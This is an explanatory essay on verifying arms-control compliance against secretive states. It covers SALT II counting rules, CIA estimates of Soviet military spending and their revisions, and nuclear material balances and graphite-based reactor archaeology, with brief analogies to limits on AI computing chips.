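# Verifying arms-control compliance when the other side hides its budgets: circumstantial evidence and proof

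## What must verification establish, and why do states hide the figures that would help?

Arms-control verification is how states judge whether a partner to a weapons agreement is keeping it. This would be easiest if the partner published its military spending, arms production and stockpiles, and let others check the figures. Many states publish no such figures, or publish ones that no outsider believes. Their treaty partners must then rely on satellite photographs, seismic records, intercepted signals, defectors' accounts and whatever the secretive state chooses to tell them. The problem is old in naval and nuclear diplomacy, but it has lately drawn new interest because an agreement to limit the computing power behind advanced artificial intelligence would face it too.

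### From a photograph to an accusation

Monitoring is collecting information about what another state is doing, and verification is using that information to judge whether the state is keeping an agreement. The government must then make a political decision about how much the matter weighs and how to respond. *Verification*, a 1985 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides this process into more steps. An instrument gathers data, technicians process them, and analysts try to determine whether the event is a violation, usually with help from other sources. Officials then evaluate its importance for national security and choose a response, which can range from ignoring the incident, perhaps to protect an intelligence source, to abandoning the treaty. Politics plays a larger part at each step. SIPRI expects people to agree fairly easily about what the evidence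 contains, but much less easily about what it means.

SALT II, the 1979 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear forces, barred either side from raising the throw-weight of an existing intercontinental missile (roughly, the load it can carry) by more than 5 per cent. SIPRI imagined a missile test after which the available techniques could establish a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. A more skilled analyst would not help much, so a government would have to decide what evidence at that level of confidence justified.

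Those judging compliance can miss a real violation or accuse a state that has complied. SIPRI uses "false alarm" for an innocuous event that sets off the verification process as a violation would, and notes that monitors can suppress false alarms at any stage only by making that stage less sensitive to real violations. For example, a listening service that picks out messages by a handful of key words has less to sort through but will also miss messages that matter. Better instruments may reduce both errors, but with the same instruments, reducing one increases the other.

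In 1963, negotiators on a nuclear test ban had to put a number on this choice. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, treats both figures as political judgments about how much doubt each government should accept, since no seismologist had derived either one. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. American officials have since described the acceptable level of doubt with adjectives such as "adequate" and "effective", which do not specify how much doubt that is.

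### What a declaration lists and what it leaves out

States get their information through three main channels. One is national technical means, the satellites, seismometers and signal interception that a state uses without entering the other side's territory. SIPRI's *The technology of verification* describes these instruments as the same ones used for military and political intelligence, so in practice this is spying that the target has agreed to tolerate. In Article XV of SALT II, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each side explicitly agreed not to interfere with the other's technical means or use deliberate concealment that impeded them. But neither side had to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so work that had always been done indoors could stay indoors.

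A declaration is a state's own statement of what it holds or has produced. The SALT II parties agreed on a database of their strategic arms by category and committed to maintaining it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that also considered compliance questions. In an on-site inspection, foreign observers visit the location in person.

A declaration can be correct in every line and still mislead by leaving something out. Inspectors can test its correctness by visiting the listed sites and comparing what they find with the list, but to test its completeness they would have to rule out every unlisted site. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) found that available procedures could verify declared nuclear stocks at declared sites with high confidence, but that undeclared stocks posed the largest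 challenge. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons. Even if the weapons were unshielded, a detector would have to come within about 100 metres to pick up their radiation. Commercial vans could also move them without an escort.

South Africa secretly made six nuclear weapons and took them apart again before its president, F. W. de Klerk, revealed the programme in March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency easily confirmed that the declared uranium was in storage. But to check whether there had been more, they had to recalculate the enrichment plant's daily output over its whole working life and compare the total with the declared stock, a method known as a material balance. They found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. This doesn't prove the declaration was complete, but it is about as strong a conclusion as inspectors can reach.

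The National Academies sort the evidence of undeclared stocks into two classes. Direct evidence is the discovery of an undeclared weapon or undeclared nuclear material. If a state has agreed to declare everything, one unlisted weapon is a violation unless the state explains it promptly and satisfactorily. The state might claim that the weapon had just moved and the list was out of date, but an agreement to tag every declared weapon would remove that excuse. Circumstantial evidence consists of records and physical traces from which an analyst can infer that undeclared weapons probably exist. For instance, assembly records might contain a stretch of suspiciously uniform output, or old satellite pictures might show weapons leaving a plant in a month when its records show no activity, but neither finding would reveal where the undeclared weapons are.

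The National Academies thought a leak from an insider was the most reliable way to discover a hidden store, and warned against assuming that inspectors would be likely to find one. Verification therefore has to rely heavily on circumstantial evidence when the forbidden object is small.

### Limiting what shows from outside

Negotiators have often avoided the problem by limiting something larger than the thing they feared. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) trace the practice back to the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which capped large warships and had no inspection provisions. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long. Missile silos also became hard to hide once satellites could see them, which SIPRI dates to 1961. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the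 first SALT agreements in 1972, after a missile freeze had failed in 1964. It also helped that the Soviets had by then moved their military missiles into hardened silos while still launching space rockets from open pads, so analysts could tell the two apart.

A satellite can count silos, but it cannot see how many warheads sit on the missile inside. This mattered for SALT II because many missiles of the period carried MIRVs, several warheads that a single missile releases toward separate targets. The treaty's solution was a counting rule, and FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) prints it along with the agreed statements that give it force. It worked in steps:

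- A missile type that had flown even once with two or more independently targetable warheads counted as a MIRVed type, whether or not it had also flown with one.
- If a launcher type had been through development and testing for such missiles, every launcher of that type counted as a MIRV launcher, apart from those for tests and training.
- Those launchers went toward the ceilings, which allowed 820 MIRVed land-based launchers within a total of 1,200 for all MIRVed ballistic missiles.

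The parties named the existing missile types, including the American Minuteman III and the Soviet RS-18, to prevent disputes. They also agreed to count every intercontinental missile launcher in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, against the MIRV ceilings.

No outsider could determine what a particular missile was carrying on a given day, so the rule relied instead on whether its type had ever flown with several warheads, which the other side's instruments could detect. This made the count less accurate, since a missile with one warhead could count as if it carried several. The later START treaty kept the principle. Under the text in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, a new missile type counts as carrying the largest number of warheads it has carried in a flight test.

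Where no visible difference existed, the parties sometimes agreed to create one. In SALT II, the Soviet Union undertook to alter 31 Myasishchev tanker aircraft within six months of the treaty's entry into force, so that observers could see that the planes were unable to serve as heavy bombers. The treaty never entered into force because neither side ratified it, but according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, both honoured its terms until 1986.

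Some technologies are hard to inspect without exposing unrelated secrets. Vaynman, in work with Tristan Volpe that Daley takes up, explains this by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need a closer look, and if the technology is widespread, each inspection reveals more information unrelated to the agreement. Fixed missiles are easy to identify as military and are not widely integrated. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain many trade secrets. Nuclear power is a mixed case. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside, but they learn little else there because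 the plant is fairly isolated from the rest of the country's forces.

The scheme does not fully explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no standing verification system. Daley notes that disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls also contributed. He puts large clusters of AI chips somewhere between missiles and fermenters, because their buildings and power supply are easy to see, but companies, spies and soldiers may all use the same chips.

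### Why a state that complies may still refuse to be seen

Coe and Vaynman start by asking why arms-control agreements are rare. A state that is complying could show it by letting others look around, and both sides would then save the cost of an arms race. The natural suspicion that a secretive state is hiding something forbidden does not explain why so few states make such agreements.

In their model one state could arm and the other watches. The watcher offers concessions in exchange for restraint. In any period the first state can secretly invest in weapons at a cost *k*, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher still detects the attempt with probability τ. A deal that relies on the watcher's own means is possible only if, in slightly simplified notation,

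δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side represents the temptation to cheat, where G is what the first state gains by being newly armed instead of caught and punished, and δ discounts the future. On the left, S is the value that the deal saves for the two sides together, and the bracket is the chance that cheating comes to light, either through detection or because the effort succeeds and so reveals itself. If λ were 0.1, for illustration, a detection chance of 0.5 would give a 55 per cent chance of exposure per period, and a detection chance of 0.9 would give 91 per cent. The basic model includes missed violations but no false accusations. Coe and Vaynman add that a modest rate of false accusations would not change the results, but a higher rate would make any deal harder to sustain, because a state might comply and be punished anyway.

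If τ is too low, the first state can raise it by admitting inspectors. But inspectors may also learn things that would help the watcher in a war, and if they learn enough, the watcher gains more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the bargain. A deal is therefore impossible when the minimum τ needed for transparency exceeds the maximum that security allows. Without the security problem, the model always yields a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, and monitoring never needs to be perfect.

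British papers from the early 1930s show that a state may fear inspection because it would reveal a shortage. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspection might disclose stocks of war material, some of which had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. The First Lord spoke of the bareness of the cupboard. Ministers also feared that France would discover how little Britain's promise to defend it under the Locarno treaty was worth. An honest budget or accurate production figures could expose the same kind of weakness, so a weak state has as good a reason to withhold them as a cheating one.

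Open societies also have reasons to limit inspection. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American policy makers eventually decided that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might see stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower access. The Americans had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles, though they knew that it might miss some violations. Soviet political leaders had come to believe that their generals resisted inspection mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence, a motive that, like protecting military technology, didn't imply cheating on the treaty.

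These documents show that officials worried about exposure. They are weaker evidence that exposure was the main obstacle to arms control, because governments that did not want a limit could also have used objections to inspectors as an excuse.

Iraq is the hardest case to interpret. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life and his regime. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Other scholars have argued that he wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had banned weapons, but Koblentz finds no corroborating evidence for this. High-level American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons,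 although some of their own analysts attributed it to concern for the regime's security.

The pattern of refusals could not have settled the argument at the time. Almost all the obstructed visits involved presidential palaces or the Special Security Office, whose job was to guard Saddam and conceal his weapons programmes. Outsiders should have expected refusals there whether or not any weapons remained.

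## Can military spending be limited or estimated when the budget is secret?

Governments discussed ceilings on military spending at length in the 1930s and again in the 1970s. Neither effort produced a binding limit, partly because nobody could say with confidence what another country was spending. In principle, a ceiling could spare inspectors the search for small hidden weapons, such as warheads in a building the size of a house. Every weapon costs money, so a state held to a fixed total could build more of one kind only by giving up another.

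### Attempts to cap the budget

The League of Nations' disarmament conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, asked a committee of budget experts to study limits on military spending. They compared accounts from many governments and found that each defined "military spending" differently. One state might pay for frontier guards, pensions or strategic railways from its defence budget, while another paid for them from a civilian ministry's budget. Several currencies also lost much of their value during the Depression, so a ceiling set in pounds or dollars would have allowed a different quantity of arms each year. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference never agreed on a limit.

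Germany then paid for much of its early rearmament outside the published budget, through Mefo bills. Mefo was a shell company with hardly any capital or business of its own. A manufacturer that had delivered weapons drew a bill on Mefo, which is a written claim to payment at a later date. It could exchange the bill for cash at a bank straight away, because the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, had promised to buy such bills. The army had its weapons and the state owed the money, but the debt did not appear in the budget as military spending. (Japan's navy buried the cost of its largest battleships under the names of other ships.)

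In 1973 the Soviet Union proposed at the United Nations that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by the same percentage and give part of the savings to poorer countries. Western governments objected that they could not check a Soviet cut. Moscow published one number a year for "defence", with no breakdown. Becker (1980), in *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure*, notes that Moscow had disclosed more in the 1940s and had released no figures on weapons production for any year since the Second World War.

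That one number could also change without any change in the forces. NATO's *Western Estimates of Defence Expenditure in Communist Countries* (1968), a draft by the alliance's economists, records a rise of about 15 per cent in the Soviet defence budget for 1968. The experts thought the real increase was probably about half of that. Moscow had been keeping the price of military equipment low by subsidising arms factories from another part of the state budget, and it now charged some of those subsidies to the defence ministry. It could lower the defence budget the same way, and so might have met a percentage cut without reducing its forces.

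The General Assembly asked experts to work out how to compare budgets, and in 1980 it adopted a standard reporting form. The form divides spending by type, such as pay, procurement and research, and by branch of the armed forces. This settled some of the disagreement over definitions. But reporting was voluntary, the Soviet Union did not report at first, and nobody inspected the accounts behind the figures other states sent.

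### Counting weapons and pricing them

The United States needed an estimate of Soviet spending with or without an agreement to limit it, because American officials compared the two countries' spending to justify their own budget. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used the building-block method instead of relying on the published Soviet figure. Its analysts counted Soviet forces and weapons, multiplied each count by an estimated price, and added up the results. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1966-76* (1977) explains the method.

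The count drew on everything American intelligence had collected about Soviet units, manpower and equipment. For 1966 to 1976, it included more than 3,000 intercontinental missiles and about 30,000 tanks produced for Soviet forces.

Analysts then estimated what each item would cost in the United States. For most aircraft, missiles and ships, they entered the Soviet weapon's characteristics, such as weight, thrust or speed, into equations that related these to cost and had been fitted to American weapons. The United States had obtained a few pieces of Soviet equipment, and cost analysts from American arms manufacturers priced those part by part. Where there was too little information for either method, as with some ammunition, analysts used the price of a similar American item or estimated the cost by weight. They priced soldiers at American rates of pay, and aircraft fuel at American prices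 multiplied by the estimated number of flying hours.

Military research was an exception because analysts could not observe enough of it to count. They instead estimated its cost in rubles from published Soviet statistics and converted the result into dollars. They considered this estimate the least reliable part of the total.

The CIA estimated Soviet military spending for 1976 at $118 billion in 1975 prices, leaving out pensions, compared with American spending of $84 billion. This figure is what it would have cost to reproduce the Soviet forces in the United States, not what the Soviet Union paid for them. The CIA counted each Soviet conscript, for example, at an American soldier's wage. It believed the total was unlikely to be wrong by more than 15 per cent, but described this judgment as "subjective and not the result of rigorous statistical measurement".

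To estimate the military's burden on the Soviet economy, analysts needed a total for military spending in rubles. They used Soviet prices where they knew them, but for much of the hardware they had to convert dollar prices using a ratio for that type of equipment. According to *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), an article in Business Week, most of these ratios were based on the prices of related civilian goods because so little was known about weapons prices. The CIA's last full collection of civilian prices dated from a 1955 Soviet price reform, and analysts had been updating it for 20 years with estimates of later price changes.

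The choice of ruble-dollar ratio mattered a great deal. The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), prepared for the agency's director, put that year's investment in Moscow's missile-defence system at 100 million rubles, or $165 million, and in interceptor aircraft at 300 million rubles, or $720 million. That is $1.65 per ruble for missile defence and $2.40 per ruble for interceptors. Converting the aircraft's dollar value at the missile-defence ratio would have given 436 million rubles instead of 300 million. For the whole Soviet military and space effort, the notes gave 20.4 billion rubles, or about $56 billion, which is roughly $2.75 per ruble.

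Even with perfect prices, the comparison would depend on the currency. Countries tend to use more of whatever is cheap at home. If one country has cheap soldiers and the other has cheap electronics, pricing both forces in the second country's currency makes the first country's many soldiers look expensive. Economists call this the index number problem. In 1976 the Soviet military effort was about 40 per cent larger than the American one in dollars, and about 25 per cent larger in rubles. Franklyn Holzman, an economist at Tufts University, based much of his criticism of the CIA on this bias, arguing that the dollar comparison exaggerated the Soviet lead.

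Becker, an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the American military, expected that a more detailed ruble calculation would shrink the lead further. The calculation would also have been hard to do, because Soviet industry could not make some American weapons at any reasonable cost, so they had no meaningful ruble price. The agency also had few customers for it. Becker quotes an Air Force intelligence chief who thought ruble comparisons rather meaningless for American planners, "since we don't spend rubles".

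### Starting from the published budget

European experts at NATO began with the official Soviet figure and added what they thought it left out. According to the NATO draft, they assumed that the budget covered pay, operating costs, most new weapons and the construction of military facilities. They then looked elsewhere in the state's accounts for spending on internal security forces, some naval construction, strategic reserves, subsidies to arms factories and most military and space research. The official budget for 1967 was 14.5 billion rubles. With the additions, the European estimates were 8 to 11.5 per cent of gross national product (GNP), which implies a total of roughly 19 to 28 billion rubles.

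The Americans' building-block figure for the same year was 20.5 billion rubles, or about 9 per cent of their estimate of Soviet GNP. They thought the share might be as high as 10 per cent because prices were uncertain, and the draft suggested that as a round figure for the European estimates too.

Two different methods gave nearly the same answer, but this was weaker evidence than usual that both were right, because they measured different things. The Americans used 1955 prices and included the entire Soviet space programme, while the Europeans used current prices and included only the part of the programme they thought was military. The methods were also not fully independent, because the Europeans sometimes estimated the price of a missing item from the cost of a comparable Western one.

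The budget method also requires knowing what the published number covers, which could change from year to year. East Germany's defence budget for 1968 rose by 61 per cent, but NATO's experts did not believe that its real spending had risen nearly as much. *Les dépenses militaires soviétiques ou le fardeau de la défense soviétique* (Jacobsen, 1986) still found no consensus on what, or how much, the other Soviet accounts contained. *Report speculates on Soviet military spending* (Foyen, 1988), a Reuters report, described a SIPRI study that Jacobsen had worked on. The study put actual spending at probably five to seven times the official figure, which had amounted to barely 2 per cent of national output.

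The budget method can account for hidden weapons, whereas a building-block estimate includes only the missiles on the analyst's list. A state's financial records can include the cost of a missile that no foreigner has seen, provided the records are genuine and the analyst reads them correctly. Becker recommended maintaining both kinds of estimate as checks on each other, although the budget method could not show which forces the money had gone to.

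### The revision of 1976

Shortly before 1976 the CIA still thought Soviet military spending was modest in ruble terms. CIA's *Soviet Defense Spending* put it at about 28 billion rubles for 1974, growing by about 3 per cent a year. The agency's estimates at that time implied that the military took 6 to 8 per cent of GNP. Critics on the right found this hard to believe. The columnist Joseph Alsop had remarked in 1974 that even if the true figure were 9 per cent, there would be "nothing much to worry about".

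In May 1976 the CIA announced that it had underestimated Soviet military spending. According to *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, a retrospective by Noren, one of the agency's own economists, the new estimate for 1975 was 55 to 60 billion rubles, on a broad definition that the Soviet government might itself have used. A year earlier the comparable estimate had been 34 billion. The agency also raised its estimate of military spending's share of GNP since 1970 from under 8 per cent to between 11 and 13 per cent, and its estimate of annual growth from 3 per cent to 4 or 5. It attributed about 90 per cent of the increase to a better understanding of ruble prices and costs, and said that it had not discovered larger programmes. The Soviet arms industry was much less efficient than analysts had assumed, so the same weapons used up more of the economy.

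The dollar total barely changed, which supports this explanation. The dollar and ruble totals used the same count of Soviet forces, so both should have gone up if analysts had found thousands of extra tanks.

The Business Week article gives reasons for doubt. It broke the revised estimate down by type of spending and found that most of the increase was in weapons and military construction. The estimate for military research rose by 9 per cent, for troops by 24 per cent, and for maintenance and operations from 4.3 billion rubles to 11 billion. By subtraction, the estimate for weapons and construction rose from about 5.5 billion rubles to 21 billion. A CIA official had told Congress that Soviet military production was about half as efficient as the agency had thought. This would double the cost of weapons, but the new estimate for weapons and construction was nearly four times the old one.

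According to the article, a joint task force of the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency reviewed the estimates in late 1974 or early 1975, before the price revision. It raised the share going to weapons and construction from about 20 per cent to about 40 per cent, while trimming other items so that the total stayed about the same. On a total of 27.5 billion rubles, that would raise weapons and construction from 5.5 billion to 11 billion. The halving of efficiency would then double that to 22 billion, close to the published figure. Business Week inferred from the higher share that the task force had decided Soviet weapons were more numerous, or better, than the CIA had believed. If this reconstruction is right, the CIA was correct that the 1976 revision was mostly about prices, but an earlier change had probably involved the weapons themselves.

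The agency discovered the error through classified Soviet documents, not by refining its method. According to the article, one analyst from the CIA and one from the DIA had obtained permission to try to acquire classified Soviet assessments of Soviet defence costs. The documents showed that the CIA's figure for 1970 was only about half what it should have been. An unnamed analyst told the magazine that economic analysis could probably never have caught the mistake. Daniel Graham, a former head of the DIA, claimed that CIA officials wanted to suppress this evidence, and that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had to insist on a review. Graham was a leading critic of the agency, so his account of its motives calls for some caution.

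### Critics and later revisions

The CIA's revised estimates satisfied almost nobody. William Lee, a consultant who had spent 11 years at the CIA, agreed that the agency had underestimated the cost of Soviet weapons but thought even the new figures were too low. Steven Rosefielde, an economist at the University of North Carolina, believed the errors were worst for advanced technology and that this still left much of the gap unexplained. Graham told a congressional hearing that the Soviet Union had consistently spent 15 per cent of its GNP on the military, so only the estimates had changed.

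Critics on the left suspected that the CIA had given in to the Pentagon. Becker cites one pseudonymous article that even accused the agency of doctoring its counts of Soviet forces. Hawks took the higher share as confirmation of a Soviet drive for superiority, while Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, thought it meant Soviet leaders would find it much harder to expand their forces further. Aspin's reading follows more directly from the CIA's explanation, since an inefficient arms industry burdens its own country.

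The next big correction was downward, and this time it involved the count of weapons. In 1978 the CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects* forecast that spending would keep rising into the 1980s at close to its long-run rate of 4 to 5 per cent a year. A large study in 1981, which drew on more than 40 research projects, reached much the same conclusion from the weapons the Soviet Union had under development and what its forces seemed to need. But Noren recounts that when analysts rechecked the physical estimates, they found that purchases of new weapons had been flat since 1976. The agency had missed the change for about six years, partly because it had inferred future spending from the programmes it could see in progress.

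Noren says the new estimate met strong resistance from senior CIA officials and the Department of Defense. President Reagan's military build-up was accelerating, and a finding that Soviet procurement had stalled did not help the case for it. If Graham was right about the earlier episode, officials had resisted first a correction that made the Soviet effort look larger and then one that made it look smaller. This suggests that both politics and attachment to existing estimates contributed to the resistance.

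The CIA and the DIA also came to disagree about how fast Soviet weapons purchases were growing. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, reporting on a joint assessment in 1986, says that both agencies now put the growth of total spending between 1974 and 1985 at 2 per cent a year and dated the slowdown to 1974. But for weapons purchases after 1981, the CIA estimated growth of 1 per cent a year and the DIA 3 to 4 per cent. The DIA had looked only at 350 major weapons systems, while the CIA had tried to include everything, so the difference may have come from what each agency counted rather than from disagreement about any particular weapon.

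Changes in the price base moved the figures again. American officials revised their estimate of the military's share of Soviet GNP in the early 1970s from under 8 per cent to 11–13 per cent in 1976, and to 12–14 per cent in the joint assessment of 1986. CIA estimates from the late 1980s, in 1982 prices, put the share at 14–16 per cent for the whole period from 1960 to 1990. In dollar terms, the 1977 report had put the Soviet lead in 1976 at about 40 per cent, but a later CIA comparison in 1983 prices put it at 50 per cent.

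In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government released a defence total far larger than those Moscow had been publishing, though still well below the CIA's estimates. The release confirmed that the old figure had been incomplete but did not establish the true one. Harrison, in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, examined a 1982 document that gives much higher figures than any earlier estimate or disclosure, but he could not be certain that it was authentic. Historians therefore still have no agreed total to check the CIA's estimates against.

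### Why a higher total is not a hidden weapon

An invented example shows what the building-block method can detect. Suppose a country has 100 missiles, and foreign analysts have counted them all and assume each costs 2 million rubles. The table shows what happens to the estimate if the analysts correct the price, and what happens if the country secretly builds 20 more missiles.

| Case | Missiles that exist | Missiles counted | Assumed price (million rubles) | Estimated spending (million rubles) |
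|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Analysts double the price | 100 | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Country hides 20 more missiles | 120 | 100 | 2 | 200 |

A building-block estimate multiplies the number of weapons analysts have counted by the prices they assign. Doubling the assumed price of a missile doubles the estimate for missiles, even if the count stays the same. Missiles that analysts haven't counted add nothing to the total, so the total is not independent evidence of hidden weapons. An official who wants to show that another state is hiding missiles has to find support for the count itself. Becker thought it possible, even likely, that the CIA's estimates missed some Soviet activity because analysts had not counted it, although he saw little sign that the shortfall was large.

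Now suppose a defector brings out genuine accounts showing that the country spent 400 million rubles on missiles. This independent evidence shows that the estimate of 200 million was wrong, but not why. The country might have 100 missiles that cost 4 million rubles each, 200 that cost 2 million, or 120 that cost about 3.3 million. American officials faced this problem after they obtained the Soviet documents in the 1970s. The documents established that the estimated total was too low, and people then argued for years about how much of the gap came from higher prices and how much from additional weapons. To infer hidden weapons from such a gap, an analyst must know the prices well enough to rule out a pricing error of the same size.

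Analysts never knew Soviet prices precisely. The CIA's 1978 assessment put Soviet spending in 1977 at 53 to 58 billion rubles on the narrower American definition. The intercontinental forces that SALT II would limit had taken a little over 10 per cent of spending, or perhaps 6 billion rubles a year. The agency thought its dollar total was accurate to within 15 per cent. Even if the ruble total had been that accurate, it could have been off by about 8 billion rubles, more than the entire cost of the forces covered by the treaty, and a violation would have cost only a fraction of what those forces did. The agency also expected that a SALT II agreement would not significantly slow the growth of Soviet spending. Total spending would therefore have looked much the same whether Moscow kept the treaty or broke it.

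Cost estimates were more useful for testing claims that another country was building a very large force. Noren describes an early case in which CIA economists examined official projections of Soviet and Chinese air defences and concluded that the numbers of fighters and missiles were unrealistically high. They reasoned that building so many would have slowed the growth of heavy industry and required the electronics industry to expand much more than anyone expected. Such an estimate can show that an alleged arsenal is larger than an economy could comfortably support, but it is much less useful for assessing a small arsenal, which almost any industrial state could afford.

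### Estimates of China and Russia today

Estimates of Chinese and Russian military spending still differ because of the same choices about what to count and how to convert currencies. China publishes a defence budget, and outside analysts add items they believe it omits, such as paramilitary police and some military research. Russia has classified a large part of its military spending. In both cases, analysts must also choose how to convert yuan or rubles into dollars. The market exchange rate understates what the money buys at home if soldiers and weapons are cheaper there, but correcting for local prices requires data on military prices, which are mostly secret.

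Decisions about missing items and prices can produce very different totals even when analysts agree about every weapon. In a hypothetical example, an official budget is worth 100 at the market exchange rate. An analyst who adds a third for missing items gets 133. Another who accepts those additions but believes the money buys twice as much at home gets 267. Most of the increase from 100 to 267 comes from the price adjustment, as it did in the CIA's 1976 revision. Anyone estimating how many chips an AI company owns from its reported spending would face the same problem without knowing what it paid for each chip.

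An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence policy, concludes that the United States doesn't really know how its military spending compares with its main adversaries'. US intelligence agencies may still know a good deal about those countries' forces, since satellite photographs of a shipyard don't depend on exchange rates. A treaty partner looking for undeclared production would do better to start from physical quantities, such as the material that went into a plant, than from spending.

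## Can hidden production be inferred from materials and physical traces?

Uranium that enters an enrichment plant either leaves as product or waste or stays in the pipes. A reactor that makes plutonium changes the materials around its fuel, and the changes last for decades. Inspectors can compare these quantities and traces with a state's declaration without knowing what anything cost. The method has worked well for a small programme whose government opened its files, but for the largest arsenals, ordinary measurement errors are large enough to hide hundreds of undeclared weapons.

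### What went in and what came out

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. About 0.71 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that bomb makers need, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant divides the mixture into a small stream with much more uranium-235 and a large stream with less, known as depleted uranium. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the total weight and the weight of uranium-235 must each balance. The National Academies illustrate this with a plant that makes highly enriched uranium for weapons:

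| Material | Uranium (kg) | Share that is uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium going in | 1,000 | 0.71% | 7.1 |
| Highly enriched uranium coming out | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Depleted uranium coming out | 996 | 0.35% | 3.5 |

An inspector who knows the weight of the feed and the three concentrations can calculate the product without seeing it. If *P* is the weight of highly enriched uranium, then

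0.90*P* + 0.0035(1,000 − *P*) = 7.1

and *P* comes to about 4 kilograms. If the state has declared only 3, either a kilogram is missing or one of the measurements is wrong.

Small errors in measuring the waste matter a great deal because there is so much of it. If the depleted uranium in this example contained 0.30 per cent uranium-235 instead of 0.35, the plant would have made 14 per cent more weapons uranium, for a total of about 4.6 kilograms. United Nations inspectors applied similar reasoning to Iraq's imports of bacterial growth medium, and a treaty partner could apply it to AI chips if it knew how many a factory had made.

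Most of the numbers come from the inspected state's own records, so inspectors have to audit them. They can compare the uranium a plant received with what it shipped, and the enrichment work it recorded with what its machinery could have done. Gaseous diffusion plants, an older type of enrichment plant, use so much electricity that power bills provide another check. For plutonium, inspectors audit records of the fuel loaded into each reactor, its monthly heat output, and the plutonium and waste that came out of the reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve used fuel to extract the plutonium.

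Forensic specialists should be able to detect recent changes to paper records, but the National Academies warn that electronic records may be impossible to authenticate. Genuine records can also be wrong. Staff in the early nuclear programmes worked in a hurry and probably tracked cheap materials such as depleted uranium less carefully than plutonium.

American plutonium accounts show how large a gap can arise without concealment. By the official estimate, the United States made or acquired 2.8 tons more plutonium than it can find in its stocks or account for in tests, waste and other removals. The National Academies attribute this gap, about 2.5 per cent of production, to errors in measurement and record keeping, overestimates of what the reactors made and underestimates of what went into waste. The gap is 350 times the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts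 as a "significant quantity" of plutonium, enough for a state's first weapon. A foreign inspector could not tell from the figures alone whether the missing plutonium was in a waste tank or a secret store, or had never existed.

### Reading a reactor's history from its graphite

Inspectors can check some records against the plant itself, a practice known as nuclear archaeology. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 captures neutrons inside a reactor. Many military reactors surround the fuel with graphite blocks, which also absorb neutrons and stay in place for the reactor's whole life. Titanium-48, a common impurity in graphite, becomes titanium-49 when it captures a neutron, so the ratio of titanium-48 to titanium-49 falls as the reactor runs.

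To estimate how much plutonium a graphite reactor has produced, inspectors drill samples from a few hundred places in the graphite and measure the isotopes of elements such as titanium. They compare the isotope ratios with those found in nature to work out how many neutrons passed through each place, then use a computer model of the reactor to convert the results into a lifetime total. They can do this without knowing how much titanium the graphite contained at the start, but they need the state's cooperation because they have to make sizeable holes in its reactor.

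The physicist Steve Fetter proposed the method in 1993, and an American government laboratory developed it. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013) reports that a trial at a British reactor was accurate to between 1 and 5 per cent. The National Academies thought 2 per cent was possible with titanium if physicists measured more precisely how readily titanium captures neutrons.

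Accuracy to within 2 per cent is impressive for a reactor that may have shut down decades ago, but when the total is large, the error is still a lot of plutonium. The nine graphite reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, made 76.4 tons, so a 2 per cent error would be about 1.5 tons, or roughly 190 significant quantities. Essentially all of Russia's plutonium came from 13 graphite reactors, which the National Academies thought inspectors could measure at relatively small cost. A joint American-Russian experiment on one of them was under discussion, but by early 2005 nobody had funded it.

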